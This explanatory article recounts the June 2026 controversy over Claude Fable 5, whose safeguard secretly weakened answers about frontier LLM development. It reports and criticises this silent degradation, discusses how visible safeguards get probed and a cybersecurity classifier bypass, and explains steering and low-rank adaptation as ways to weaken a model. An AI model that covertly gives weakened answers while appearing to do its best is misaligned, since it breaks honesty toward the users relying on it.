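# Anthropic's revised notices for Claude Fable 5: visible switches to Opus 4.8 and explained API refusals

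## Claude Fable 5 and the events of June 2026

Claude Fable 5 is a large language model that the AI company Anthropic released to the public on 9 June 2026. It belongs to a class of models that Anthropic had previously considered too dangerous to release to the public, and it came with safeguards that hand requests on certain subjects to a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic told users about the switch on most of these subjects, but when they asked about building leading language models, Fable gave deliberately weakened answers without telling them. Researchers and developers objected within hours, and within two days Anthropic had apologized and promised to make this safeguard visible too.

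Fable 5 has since had successors. Anthropic's developer documentation page *Claude Fable 5* now lists it as a legacy model that the company will retire no earlier than 9 June 2027. According to the current edition of Anthropic's developer guide *Refusals and fallback*, the same form of refusal now applies across much of the Claude range, from Fable 5.1 to Haiku 5.5.

### One model in two versions

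Anthropic launched Fable 5 together with Claude Mythos 5. The two share the same weights, the numbers set during training that determine how a model answers, but their safeguards differ. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the pair describes Fable as the configuration for general use, with additional safeguards, and Mythos as the configuration for a small number of trusted partners, with the relevant safeguards lifted.

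The split goes back to April 2026, when Anthropic announced the first model of this class, Claude Mythos Preview. In *Anthropic releases its first Mythos-class model to the public*, the Fortune reporter Nolan (2026) recounted that the model was so good at finding weaknesses in software that Anthropic gave it only to selected partners, mainly for security work, under a program called Project Glasswing. Mythos 5 went to the same partners in June, while Anthropic used Fable 5 to sell most of the same abilities to everybody else. Anthropic's own pages do not quite agree on how many safeguards Mythos 5 lacks. *Introducing Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* tells developers that it lacks Fable's safety classifiers altogether, whereas the launch post of 9 June mentions only safeguards lifted "in some areas".

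Claude Opus 4.8, a separate model, was Anthropic's most capable model below the Mythos class when Fable 5 launched, and it cost half as much as Fable. According to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026), Opus can safely receive the high-risk requests switched from Fable because it lacks the reasoning ability to complete them. This explanation is a little too broad, since many of the requests Opus receives are ordinary. Anthropic expects Opus to give a helpful answer to most legitimate requests that Fable's safeguards block, according to its user help page *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5*.

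In Anthropic's tests, Fable scored about as well as Mythos 5 when its safeguards stayed inactive, but its scores fell to about the level of Opus 4.8 when they acted. Someone who selects Fable therefore gets one of two levels of ability, depending on the subject, and needs to know which model produced an answer to judge how far to rely on it.

### Classifiers, fallbacks and refusals

A safety classifier is a separate AI system that checks requests and outputs and flags those in a restricted area. Like a spam filter, it sometimes misses what it should catch and sometimes flags a harmless request, which is called a false positive. Anthropic set Fable's classifiers cautiously and accepted in advance that they would produce many false positives.

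Fallback means answering a flagged request with a less capable model than the one the user chose. For example, a student who asks Fable about toxicology in the Claude app may get a reply from Opus 4.8, and that reply is often perfectly good. A notice is the message or data field that shows the user, at the time, that a safeguard has acted.

Many people use Claude without ever opening the Claude app. A travel company, for example, can build a chat window into its booking site and send each customer's question to Anthropic through an application programming interface (API), which lets one program send requests to another. If Fable's classifiers flag a request sent this way, it goes to a fallback model only if the developer has arranged for one. Otherwise, the developer's program receives a normal response, marked "refusal", which reports that the classifiers declined the request. In the June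 edition of its developer guide, Anthropic stressed that a refusal is not a technical error. A program can read the refusal and send the same request to another model.

The last term is the system card, the long document in which a developer reports a model's tests, risks and safeguards at release. It is similar to the leaflet in a box of medicine. The card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 was 319 pages long.

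### The launch and the protest

Anthropic released both models on Tuesday 9 June. Its launch post listed three restricted areas: cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and distillation (extracting a model's abilities to train a competing model). Requests that the classifiers flagged in any of these areas would go to Opus 4.8, and Anthropic promised to tell users every time. Fallbacks for cybersecurity and biology were therefore visible from the first day, and neither the protest nor the later change concerned them.

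The dispute was over a fourth area, which the launch post did not list among the new safeguards. Anthropic calls it frontier LLM development, meaning work on building leading language models, such as pretraining pipelines, distributed training and AI chip design. Anthropic wrote in the system card that the safeguard for this area would "not be visible to the user". *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know*, by the programmer and blogger Willison (2026), reproduced the passage the next day. Under this safeguard, Fable would keep answering under its own name but less well, which amounts to silent degradation.

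The launch edition of the system card explicitly ruled out fallback to another model in this area. News reports have blurred this point; the Fortune reporter Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *After backlash, Anthropic says its AI will now tell users*, wrote that the hidden version defaulted to a less capable model. It did not, according to the system card, so the later revision introduced both the switch to Opus and the notice of it in this area.

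The passage spread on social media within hours of the release. Goldman (2026), in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*, also for Fortune, collected the reactions, and the range of people is striking. Among them were

- Nathan Lambert, a researcher on open models
- Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on science and technology policy
- Jeremy Howard, who heads the research group Fast AI
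- Behnam Neyshabur, who had co-led Anthropic's own effort to build an AI scientist.

AI safety experts who usually side with Anthropic also objected. Their arguments varied, but they agreed that a tool should either do what the user asks or make clear that it will not.

Some critics distinguished the safeguard on frontier LLM development from Fable's other restrictions. In Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables*, Lambert called only that safeguard "damaging", and described the cybersecurity and biology filters as frustrating but within Anthropic's rights, given that Anthropic tells users when they act. The reception of the model as a whole was not hostile. Goldman also quoted warm praise for its abilities, including some from Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher who had joined Anthropic the month before but still found the safeguards "a little too trigger-happy".

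### The statement of 10 June

Anthropic reversed its decision on the hidden safeguard on the evening of Wednesday 10 June, San Francisco time. Sources date the reversal to either 10 or 11 June, and both dates are right. Quiroz-Gutierrez places the company's statement to Fortune on Wednesday. Anthropic's developer account on X then published a longer version. The number in the post's address shows that it went up at 05:56 UTC on Thursday 11 June, which was 10:56 pm on Wednesday in California and 1:56 am on Thursday in New York. This was about 37 hours after Fortune reported the launch. In *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz called the hidden safeguard a serious mistake, but he credited Anthropic with fixing it within 48 hours.

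The statement announced two changes, both confined to requests about frontier LLM development. Quiroz-Gutierrez quotes the company as saying, "Starting this week, flagged requests will visibly fall back to Opus 4.8." The second change applied to the API, where "any flagged requests will return a reason for their refusal." Anthropic also promised, "You will see this every time it happens", and apologized for having made "the wrong tradeoff".

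*Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude* (Willison, 2026) records further details from Anthropic's post for developers. Anthropic wrote that the visible fallback would be the same as the one for cybersecurity and biology, extending an existing arrangement to one more subject. It also said that the stated reasons for refusals would take a few more days to reach server-side fallback, an option that lets developers name a substitute model in advance and have Anthropic's servers make the switch. Anthropic also explained that it had originally hidden the safeguard for reasons related to how easily outsiders can probe a visible one.

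The second change introduced both the API refusals in this area and the explanations for them. Under the launch policy, a developer who asked for help with, say, a distributed training system got a worse answer than Fable could have given. After the change, the same developer gets a refusal with a reason and can send the request to Opus instead. A developer without a fallback may get less text than before, but no longer mistakes a weakened answer for Fable's best.

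Anthropic continued to limit what Fable will do for people who build leading language models. Willison welcomed the end of the secrecy but thought it would have been much better to drop the whole category.

### The revised system card, the suspension and the return

On 11 June Anthropic issued a corrected edition of the system card with a list of changes at the front. Anthropic rewrote the description of the safeguard to state that a flagged request about frontier LLM development now triggers a fallback to an Opus model. It also deleted a footnote about the alignment of models under the earlier version (roughly, how well a model's behavior matches what its makers intend), and removed the word "further" from another passage to make clear that this safeguard no longer differed in nature from the rest. A late section on model welfare, meaning the possible interests of the AI system itself, still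 discusses concerns about the initial version, and Anthropic labeled it accordingly. The current edition omits the paragraph that caused the protest, but its wording survives in places such as Willison's long excerpt of 10 June.

Under Anthropic's revised text, a flagged request in the web, desktop and mobile apps automatically falls back to Opus 4.8, and the user learns which model handled it. On the API, the default is a refusal with a reason and a category naming the restricted area. These rules apply to all of Fable's fallback classifiers, so from 11 June Anthropic described one procedure for every restricted subject, instead of the two it had described two days earlier.

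On Friday 12 June, both models went offline for a separate reason. After a report that researchers had bypassed Fable's cybersecurity safeguards, the US government issued an export-control order against access by foreign nationals. Anthropic could not reliably check nationality in real time, so it suspended Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for all customers, as it announced in *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned on 1 July with a stricter cybersecurity classifier, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Bove (2026) confirmed the return for Fortune in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*.

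The order had reached Anthropic at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time, about 39 hours after the post announcing the visible fallback. Few users can have seen the new notices before July.

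## The hidden limits on requests about building AI models

The safeguard that Anthropic launched with Fable 5 worked by silent degradation, in which a provider makes the chosen model answer less well without telling the user or changing the model's name. A refusal gives the user no answer, but the user can tell what happened. A visible fallback gives the user an ordinary answer labeled with the weaker model's name.

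A weakness that the provider trains into the model for everyone is harder to distinguish from silent degradation, because users get no notice of either. But such a weakness affects all users alike, so outside testers will find it and reviewers can warn people about it. Silent degradation depends on the request, so Fable could do very well on a public coding test and still give one customer poor help with training code.

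### The launch text

The passage that announced the safeguard was on page 13 of the system card, as Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* noted. Anthropic wrote there that it would limit Claude's effectiveness on "requests targeting frontier LLM development", and gave three examples:

- pretraining pipelines, the systems that feed a new model the enormous body of text from which it first learns
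- distributed training infrastructure, the software that splits one training run across many chips
- the design of machine-learning accelerators, the chips that do the arithmetic.

Anthropic ruled out both a fallback and a notice. In the excerpt that Willison preserved, it estimated that the interventions would affect about 0.03% of traffic, "concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organizations".

Three requests in ten thousand is a small share, but the second figure means that a few customers would get most of the weakened answers. If a thousand customers each sent a thousand requests, Fable would weaken its answers to 300 of the million. If all 300 came from one customer, that customer would get weakened answers to 30% of its requests. Real customers vary in size, and a company that builds language models probably sends far more requests than average, which would lower its share. Even so, an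 AI developer could learn very little from Anthropic's estimate, though it could reassure a small business.

The estimate was also a forecast, and nobody outside Anthropic could check it because the safeguard left no trace for them to count. According to *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, many people on Twitter still confidently claimed that the true rate must have been much higher.

Anthropic gives no traffic estimate in the revised section 1.5 of the card, and it has changed its reassurance. At launch it wrote that the interventions "will not affect the vast majority of coding work"; it now writes that its classifiers "should not impact the vast majority of AI development or research". "Should" is weaker than "will", and the new wording concerns a much smaller group, the people with most reason to worry.

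Quiroz-Gutierrez mistakenly reported a hidden switch to a weaker model. The headline of the same article said Anthropic's AI "will now tell users" about requests it rejects or downgrades, which could wrongly suggest that Fable had also switched cybersecurity and biology requests in secret. Goldman had correctly reported the day before that users were visibly notified of those switches.

WinBuzzer's *Anthropic Makes Claude Fable Guardrails Visible* (2026) made a different mistake by describing the hidden safeguard as a defense against distillation, which Anthropic had listed among the visible safeguards. A company that distills Fable trains another model on its answers, whereas one doing frontier LLM development might ask Fable to debug its training software and never train on the reply. The confusion may have arisen because a rival can benefit from Fable either way.

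### Three ways to weaken an answer

Anthropic named prompt modification, steering vectors and parameter-efficient fine-tuning as methods for limiting Fable's effectiveness. Lambert pointed out in Interconnects that these methods alter either the data that reaches the model or the model itself.

In prompt modification, a system between the user and the model detects a request about a topic such as distributed training and edits the text before passing it on. It might add a hidden instruction to keep the answer short and general, or remove a detail that a good answer depends on. Fable works normally, but it answers the edited request, and the user sees only the answer.

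Steering vectors act inside the model. A language model represents the text it is processing as long lists of numbers, called activations, and passes them through many layers, each of which recalculates them. Researchers have found that some directions in this space of numbers correspond to traits of the output, such as its tone or its truthfulness. A common way to find such a direction goes as follows:

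1. Collect two sets of texts that differ in one trait, for example expert answers and sloppy ones.
2. Run the model on both sets and record its activations at one layer.
3. Average the activations for each set, and subtract the expert average from the sloppy one.

The result is a vector *v* that points from expert toward sloppy. While the model is answering a flagged request, the provider's software replaces the activations *h* at that layer with *h* + α*v*, where α sets the strength of the push. If the activations were (2, 5, 1), the vector (1, −2, 0) and the strength 0.5, the next layer would receive (2.5, 4, 1). Real activation lists contain thousands of numbers. Every later layer works from the altered values, so a small push can change the whole answer, and too large a push turns it into nonsense. Anthropic also uses steering for research. In one experiment described in the system card,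 its researchers steered Mythos 5 away from awareness of being graded and looked at how its communication changed.

Fine-tuning means training a finished model a little further on new examples. This usually adjusts all of the model's weights, which is expensive and produces a second full-sized model. With parameter-efficient fine-tuning (PEFT), engineers freeze the original weights and train only a small number of extra ones.

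In the best-known version, low-rank adaptation, the extra weights form two thin matrices, *B* and *A*, and the model computes with *W* + *BA* instead of a large matrix *W* alone. If *W* has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it holds about 16.8 million numbers. If *B* is eight columns wide and *A* is eight rows high, together they hold 65,536, or about 0.4% as many. To weaken a model on one subject, engineers could train these extra weights on mediocre answers to questions about that subject. The provider can then load the add-on only for flagged requests, whereas a weakness trained into the model itself would affect everyone.

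These explanations describe the techniques in general. Anthropic introduced its list with "such as" and did not say which method it used when, whether it combined them, or how strongly it applied them. It did not describe the resulting answers either. A flagged user may have received merely vague advice or faulty code, which are very different ways to treat a customer. Critics who spoke of sabotage assumed something close to faulty code, but Anthropic's phrase "limit effectiveness" could describe either.

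### Apparent distress in the prototypes

Anthropic disclosed some details of how the safeguard behaved in the system card's chapter on model welfare. In section 7.6, it described the initial version as a "runtime modification of Claude's capabilities", meaning a change made while the model is in use. Early prototypes caused repeated reasoning failures in running copies of Mythos 5, which led to apparent distress. Anthropic compared the behavior to "answer thrashing", which it had documented in Mythos Preview. In answer thrashing, a model repeatedly writes a different answer from the one it reached in its reasoning, and its text shows growing frustration.

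Anthropic then tracked apparent distress through outward signs and through probes, small detectors that read a model's internal activations. By these measures, the version of the safeguard it launched caused no more distress than Mythos 5 showed without it.

Its second concern was that the safeguard might go against the model's preferences. Anthropic gave Claude models internal documents about the safeguard and interviewed them, both by hand and with automated tools. Mythos 5 raised various concerns, and Anthropic reports resolving the central ones by launch. Mythos 5 prefers the visible replacement, which forwards requests to a less capable model, but it still expresses some concerns that Anthropic does not expect to resolve fully.

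The preference is hard to interpret. Section 7.6 gives no numbers for it, and according to the card's summary, Mythos 5 was unusually skeptical of its own self-reports and repeatedly asked Anthropic to check them against its internal states. The reasoning failures matter even if language models have no welfare, because they show that at least some prototypes disrupted the reasoning behind Fable's answers rather than only making the answers shorter or less specific. Anthropic evidently fixed the worst of this before launch, but it did not say how the launched version's reasoning compared with that of the unmodified model.

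### Why restrict these requests at all

Anthropic has given three reasons for limiting help with frontier LLM development, and it did not give them all at once.

Anthropic's first reason for the limits was safety. In section 1.5 of the card, it wrote that it worries about speeding up AI development as a whole, and in particular about helping other developers build systems as risky as its own "without necessarily having commensurate safeguards". In the launch edition, Anthropic also cited recent models' ability to accelerate their own development, but it dropped this remark from the revised section. In both editions, it said it was uncertain how severe these risks are.

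The worry about other developers comes from section 6.1 of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in February, when the company's most capable model was Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic listed three ways its work might speed up other developers: they might distill its models, they might obtain its trade secrets or infer from its models how to improve their own, and its commercial success might draw investment and computing capacity into the whole industry. The safeguard addresses a developer who uses Claude as an engineer, which doesn't quite match any of the three, though the list was probably not meant to be complete.

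Anthropic was also frank in the February report that it does not know whether faster AI development makes the world more or less safe. On one side, a faster pace leaves less time to study systems that are capable enough to be informative but not yet dangerous, and less time for safety practices and regulation to mature. On the other side, a faster pace might

- preserve the lead of democracies over authoritarian states
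- make it likelier that very advanced AI comes from something like today's training methods, which Anthropic thinks less prone to produce dangerous goals
- bring such AI about before computing hardware is as plentiful as it could become.

Anthropic therefore restricted a category of requests because of a risk whose direction it considers unclear. That is defensible if the worry is specifically about developers with poor safeguards, but it is a weak reason to slow everyone down.

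The second reason is contractual. Anthropic's terms of service already forbid customers from using Claude to develop competing models, and the company told Quiroz-Gutierrez that such bans are standard in the industry. But the terms alone restrain only the customers who follow them. Anthropic wrote in the card that enforcing the ban technically avoids accelerating "the actors most willing to violate these terms".

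Anthropic publicly cited national security only after the protest. A spokesperson told Fortune that the US and its allies have an advantage in advanced chips and in the software that gets the most out of them, and that the safeguards keep adversaries from using Claude to optimize their own chips. Neither the launch passage nor the revised section 1.5 mentions this. This rationale would explain why Anthropic's list includes accelerator design, which otherwise looks out of place because a company can design accelerators without training a language model. *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* took foreign adversaries to be the primary target, and added that terms of service and account bans are almost useless against them.

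The three reasons would restrict different people. An American company that trains a rival to Claude with safeguards as good as Anthropic's would break the terms of service, but it would raise no concern about national security or weaker safeguards. Anthropic would have a national-security reason to refuse a chip designer in an adversary country, even if the designer builds no competing model. A university group that studies training methods and sells nothing falls outside both the ban on competing models and the national-security reason, at least on a plain reading. The safety reason could still cover the group, because any developer can read what it publishes.

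Anthropic's classifiers detect topics, so the same question about a training pipeline triggers the same response whether it comes from Beijing, Boston or a company with excellent safeguards. To restrict only the people its reasons apply to, Anthropic would have to know who is asking.

A reader commenting on *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* guessed at a further, unstated reason. The reader suggested that Anthropic had probably trained the model on its internal documents, so Fable might reveal trade secrets when helping with a competitor's training run. Anthropic describes the training data as a proprietary mix that includes private datasets, and has not said whether its own documents are among them. But the guess fits the worry about leaks in the February report.

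### Objections to the restriction

Most of the anger in June was about the secrecy. Some critics, though, thought that Anthropic should not restrict these requests even openly.

Jeremy Howard of Fast AI argued that Anthropic had the policy backwards. If the aim is to slow self-improving AI, he wrote in a post that Quiroz-Gutierrez quoted, the lab with the best model should agree not to use it for frontier research, and everyone else should have access to it. "By definition," he wrote, "this means the frontier doesn't advance." He wrote elsewhere that under Anthropic's policy the leader keeps its best tool for itself, so the frontier advances and the imbalance of power grows.

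Howard is right about the facts. Anthropic reports extensive internal use of Mythos 5 before its release, and whatever speeds up Anthropic also adds to the "overall pace of AI development" that it says it fears. But his conclusion is true by definition only until a second laboratory uses the leader's model to overtake it. At that point the frontier has advanced, and the duty to abstain passes to the new leader. The proposal would slow whoever is ahead and help the rest catch up, including developers with weaker safeguards, which is an outcome Anthropic wants to avoid.

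Anthropic's best answer to the charge of a double standard is in its February report, which argues that a company at the frontier can develop safety practices, make them cheap enough for others to copy, and speak to governments with authority. The report adds that Anthropic does not want to keep this position at all costs. This will persuade people who already trust Anthropic with a lead, but Howard objects to one company holding such a lead, so to him it can only sound like a restatement of the problem.

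After the reversal, Lambert objected in *Anthropic walks back silently nerfing AI researchers* that science consists of ideas a community accepts after many independent people have evaluated them, and that it cannot advance inside one company. He had expected a restriction on AI research sooner or later, but said the secrecy reduced his trust in Anthropic more than a plain restriction would have. He proposes a program that would give researchers in universities and nonprofits access without the safeguards. The only valid argument he sees against open access is that Anthropic needs to know who its customers are, and a vetting program would address that.

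Anthropic already accepts this remedy in other areas. Selected partners use Mythos 5 for security work, and the system card announces a trusted access program for biology. Extending it to AI research would answer much of the objection and fit Anthropic's stated reasons better than a filter on topics. But when research is published openly, Anthropic can vet the person who asks about a new training method but not the people who later read the paper. Whether that matters depends on how much of the acceleration comes from published ideas rather than from a model's help with daily engineering. Neither side has offered evidence on this.

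*Open Platforms Beat Power Plays* accepts Fable's limits on hacking and bioweapons but also argues that the limit on competing language models is unfair, because the whole field, including Anthropic, has benefited enormously from open research. Anthropic could reply that the early research was harmless to share but that help from a Mythos-class model may not be. However, it has not shown this, and it says it is unsure how severe the danger is.

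Behnam Neyshabur, the former Anthropic researcher, worried about science outside the AI industry. In posts that Goldman quoted, he imagined a scientist who builds AI to study cancer or Alzheimer's disease and finds that Fable becomes "a bit dumb" about the AI part. The restriction's stated target is leading language models, not models for cancer research, so his example counts against it only if the classifiers flag such work by mistake. His broader claim, that concentrating these abilities slows scientific progress, does not depend on the classifiers making that mistake.

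Willison wanted the whole category gone. He found the justification, which refers to self-improving AI, "pretty science-fiction", and disliked the idea of slowing down other people's research because that research might conflict with Anthropic's goals. Parts of the system card support his skepticism. In it, Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5 was not close to replacing the company's research scientists and engineers, and that the company had seen no sustained doubling of its pace of progress due to AI. *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* describes the same tension: the model was apparently too weak to count as a risk under Anthropic's policy on automated research, yet strong enough that rivals must not use it.

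The two positions are compatible, though awkwardly. Anthropic's formal threshold concerns AI that fully automates or dramatically accelerates the work of top research teams. A model can save a competitor months of engineering while falling far short of that threshold. But the restriction is then justified by a much smaller benefit to rivals than the phrase "accelerate their own development" suggests, and Anthropic has not published an estimate of that benefit.

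The fullest defense of the restriction, as distinct from the secrecy, comes from Zvi Mowshowitz. In *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, he called it reasonable and good for Anthropic to keep its product from being used to build competing models. He also asked critics to compare Fable with the realistic alternative. He argued that this was Opus 4.8 for every request, because Anthropic was never going to give the public Mythos 5 without safeguards. By that comparison, someone whom Fable sometimes sends back to Opus has lost nothing by its release.

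That comparison is strongest for hacking, the danger that kept Mythos Preview from the public in April. It is weaker for the limit on frontier LLM development. Anthropic lists that limit among the safeguards that let it release Fable safely, but it has never said it would have withheld the model without it. If Anthropic would have released Fable anyway, researchers who build language models did lose something because of the limit.

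Despite their difference in tone, Mowshowitz and Lambert both think Anthropic was at least partly protecting its lead. Lambert considers this a reason to doubt the safety argument. Mowshowitz considers it a legitimate interest that needs no safety argument, and he faulted Anthropic for framing the measure as purely about safety. Anthropic itself calls the measures "our competitive use safeguards" in the heading of section 7.6. A company may refuse to help its competitors for ordinary commercial reasons, so Howard's complaint about a double standard has little force against a refusal on those grounds, but much more against one justified by the danger of moving too fast.

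## The case for hiding a safeguard and the case against

Anthropic did not explain why it had hidden the safeguard until it gave up the secrecy. In a post for developers on the night of 10 June, it gave its whole defense in a few sentences, then admitted that the decision was wrong. But it has not taken back the reasoning. In the same post, it wrote that users would now see more false positives because a visible safeguard is easier to get around.

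### Anthropic's argument

The defense, which *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* reprints in full, comes down to four claims:

1. When users can see a safeguard act, they learn which requests trigger it and can probe it for gaps.
2. A safeguard that people can probe has to be robust, meaning that it must withstand deliberate attempts to get past it.
3. Robustness takes time to get right, and until then it means flagging more requests, including harmless ones.
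4. A hidden safeguard gives users no such signal, so a provider can aim it narrowly and release it soon, with very few false positives.

MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Anthropic Reverses Claude Restrictions After Research Community's Pushback* quotes a spokesperson who linked visibility to false positives, saying that a visible safeguard "needs to cast a wider net to be more robust".

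Even critics of the policy accepted that visible notices make safeguards easier to probe. *Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards* (2026), a critical essay that first tries to make the strongest case for Anthropic, notes that many automated attacks send a model large numbers of requests and learn from each result. A notice gives the attacker a clear result to learn from, while a slightly worse answer does not. Zvi Mowshowitz likewise calls a visible switch an "oracle", meaning that anyone can use it to find out what the classifiers catch.

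*Redeploying Fable 5* explains why making a safeguard robust also affects harmless users, with Anthropic's cybersecurity classifiers as the example. Anthropic deliberately sets them to flag some requests that are probably harmless, and calls these requests the safety margin. Most tricks against a classifier work only slightly, so a user who gets just past it reaches only the harmless requests in the margin and gains nothing dangerous. A wider margin is safer but flags more harmless requests. Anthropic made Fable's margin much wider than that of any earlier model.

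This kind of safety margin is hard to draw around frontier LLM development. *Thoughts on Claude Fable’s silent safeguards* doubts that a clean border separates that work from the rest of AI research. If there is no such border, the margin consists largely of other people's ordinary machine-learning work, and Anthropic had a reason to want a narrow safeguard.

### Was secrecy necessary?

If secrecy protects a safeguard so well, Anthropic should have hidden its cybersecurity and biology safeguards too, since a failure there could do far more damage. *Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards* calls this confusing. Most likely, Anthropic had had time to prepare those safeguards and hid the one for frontier LLM development because it was unfinished. It had worked on the visible ones for months, and in the month before the launch it doubled the number of researchers and engineers on cybersecurity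 safeguards. An outside bug bounty, which invited people to break them, ran for over 1,000 hours. The system card has a section on robustness tests for cybersecurity but none for frontier LLM development.

Yet Anthropic produced a visible version quickly. It announced the change the day after the launch, and by 11 June it had rewritten the system card to describe it. Later that month it took less than three weeks to train the stricter cybersecurity classifier with which Fable returned. In over 99% of cases, the new classifier blocked the bypass that Amazon researchers had reported. It also flagged more routine coding and debugging. Both times Anthropic gained coverage quickly but accepted more false positives. It describes the same tradeoff in the revised section 1.5 of the system card, saying that it put robustness and coverage first to launch sooner and would improve precision afterwards.

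Making a visible filter precise takes time, but a provider can build a crude one in days. Anthropic had already accepted a crude filter for biology and chemistry, announcing at launch that most requests in those fields would go to Opus 4.8. It could have done the same for frontier LLM development on 9 June. Researchers would have complained that the filter was too broad, as biologists did, but it would not have been secret.

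Anthropic had kept Mythos-class models from the general public since April because it did not yet have strong enough safeguards, and it could also have delayed Fable for that reason. In Interconnects, Nathan Lambert argued that leaders who treated safety procedures as non-negotiable would not have released the model with an unclear filter in one of their main areas of concern. But a delay would have hurt everyone who wanted Fable, and Anthropic estimated that the hidden safeguard left 99.97% of traffic unaffected. Anthropic also had commercial reasons to hurry. Goldman noted that the company had confidentially filed for a stock-market listing just over a week earlier. A delay of a few weeks would have been better than secrecy, but a crude visible filter would have avoided both.

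### How long could the secret last?

Anthropic hid each use of the safeguard but announced its existence in the system card. The protest began with people reading the documentation, which is some evidence that the safeguard was hard to notice in use, though it had been running for only a few hours. Engadget's *Anthropic backtracks on policy that 'sabotaged' researchers' work* wrongly reported that researchers had noticed Fable quietly rerouting requests and that the documentation did not disclose it.

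Anyone Anthropic wanted to stop could read the same page. Commenters on *Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards* disagreed about how much this mattered. One expected a determined state to learn to recognize weakened answers fairly soon, so the secrecy would mainly fool people without the resources to investigate. Another replied that someone who has never seen Fable's best work on AI research may struggle to recognize a weakened answer, and that many suspicious attempts would give Anthropic a pattern to act on. If the reply is right, secrecy still delays determined users after the announcement, though nobody in the exchange could say for how long.

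The announcement alarmed honest users at once, so Anthropic faced nearly all of the suspicion that secrecy causes while keeping only some of its protection. Saying nothing would have avoided the suspicion for a while, and one commenter thought it would have been technically easy. Another thought that a whistleblower's account would then have done ten times as much damage to Anthropic's reputation. Disclosing the safeguard was much better than saying nothing, though the disclosure was badly placed.

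A developer can also discourage probing without hiding a safeguard. Anthropic has had a policy since launch of keeping all traffic on Mythos-class models for 30 days, partly to detect attacks spread over many requests. According to an Anthropic help page, the company also charges for certain refusals that arrive before the model has written anything, including those for frontier LLM development, to "disrupt coordinated attacks on our safeguards". The charge makes large-scale probing more expensive, but some honest users also have to pay it when the classifier makes a mistake.

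### A few hidden limits or many visible ones

In *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, Mowshowitz grants that, judged only by Fable's answers, the hidden safeguard was the most user-friendly choice compatible with Anthropic's requirements. He still thinks Anthropic should have known it was unacceptable, because the harm extends to people whose answers Fable never altered.

The hidden safeguard affects 0.03% of queries, but he supposes that users might worry about 3% of queries, and that 10% or even 50% of organizations might share the worry. He considers that far worse than a visible switch to a weaker model in 0.3% of cases. In a million queries, Fable would secretly weaken 300 answers and leave users suspicious of 30,000, whereas the visible safeguard would openly switch 3,000. He thinks the visible safeguard would be less disruptive even though it would affect ten times as many queries and ten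 times as many organizations. At worst, those users would get an answer from Opus 4.8, which he considers a good model.

The 3% and the 0.3% are his illustrations, and nobody has measured either. The comparison also counts a worried user and a switched user as roughly equal, though a passing doubt may do no harm and a switch may spoil an afternoon's work. But a switched user can at least respond, for instance by trying another model or reporting a mistake. Secrecy would have come out ahead only if hardly anyone outside the affected 0.03% had cared about it, which might have been true if nobody had read page 13.

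### What a weak answer would have told the user

Language models often give poor answers for ordinary reasons. If a developer got bad advice about a training script from Fable on 9 June, the cause could have been the model, the wording of the question or the hidden safeguard. A calculation shows that the bad answer alone would have been little evidence of which it was.

The following example is illustrative. Suppose that 5% of Fable's ordinary answers look weak and that every degraded answer does. If *d* is the share of answers that the safeguard degrades, the probability that a weak-looking answer is a degraded one is

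*d* / (*d* + 0.05 × (1 − *d*)).

The value of *d* is Anthropic's figure of 0.03% for an average request, but 30% for an affected organization with average traffic, as in the earlier example of a thousand customers.

| | All customers together | One affected organization |
|---|---|---|
| Requests | 1,000,000 | 1,000 |
| Degraded answers | 300 | 300 |
| Ordinary answers that look weak | 49,985 | 35 |
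| Probability that a weak-looking answer is degraded | about 0.6% | about 90% |

Most users should therefore have blamed ordinary error for a weak answer, while a few should have blamed the safeguard nearly every time. Users could not tell which group they were in, because Anthropic did not inform the affected organizations. A machine-learning researcher who saw a one-in-ten chance of working in one of them would expect 3% of answers to be degraded. The probability that a particular weak answer was degraded would then be about 38%, which is enough to suspect the safeguard but not enough to act on the suspicion.

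Some degraded answers would look good, and those are the most dangerous because nobody would think to check them. One commenter on *Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards* described a visible switch to Opus 4.8 during an analysis of possibly faulty mathematics in a machine-learning paper. The work was so good that the commenter would not have known about the switch without the notice.

### Suspicion, spoiled research and unreported mistakes

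The suspicion spread quickly. Futurism quoted a complaint that Fable's filters were already affecting research and programming for GPU inference (running trained models on graphics chips). Other researchers accused Anthropic of "shadowbanning" them, or secretly restricting their accounts. They may have been right, or they may have run into ordinary errors or triggered one of the other classifiers. Anthropic had also lost some goodwill before the launch. Goldman recalled that earlier in the year, many developers complained that Anthropic's programming tool, Claude Code, worked less well after the company quietly changed it.

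AI safety researchers were among those most exposed, because much of their work involves training models or examining model internals. *Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards* describes asking many friends in the field during the first day. Almost none could work out whether their research would trigger the safeguard, and they were extremely hesitant to use Fable as a result. Anthropic had justified the safeguard partly by the danger posed by developers without adequate safeguards, but the measure also discouraged people who work on safeguards from using the model.

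Other critics feared, according to Understanding AI, that the restrictions would keep academic researchers from benchmarking the model, meaning testing it on standard tasks to compare it with other models. If a university group tested Fable on distributed training and got a low score, it could not know whether the model or the safeguard was responsible. One commenter pointed out that Anthropic could explain away any disappointing outside result by saying that the safeguard had been active. Outsiders could then no longer check the company's published scores on such tasks.

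The same problem affects experiments that use Fable as an assistant. A subtle flaw in training code that Fable writes could produce a wrong result, and the researchers might publish it without suspecting the tool. The critics did not point to a result that the safeguard had spoiled. It ran too briefly to spoil many, and affected researchers would have had trouble knowing they were affected.

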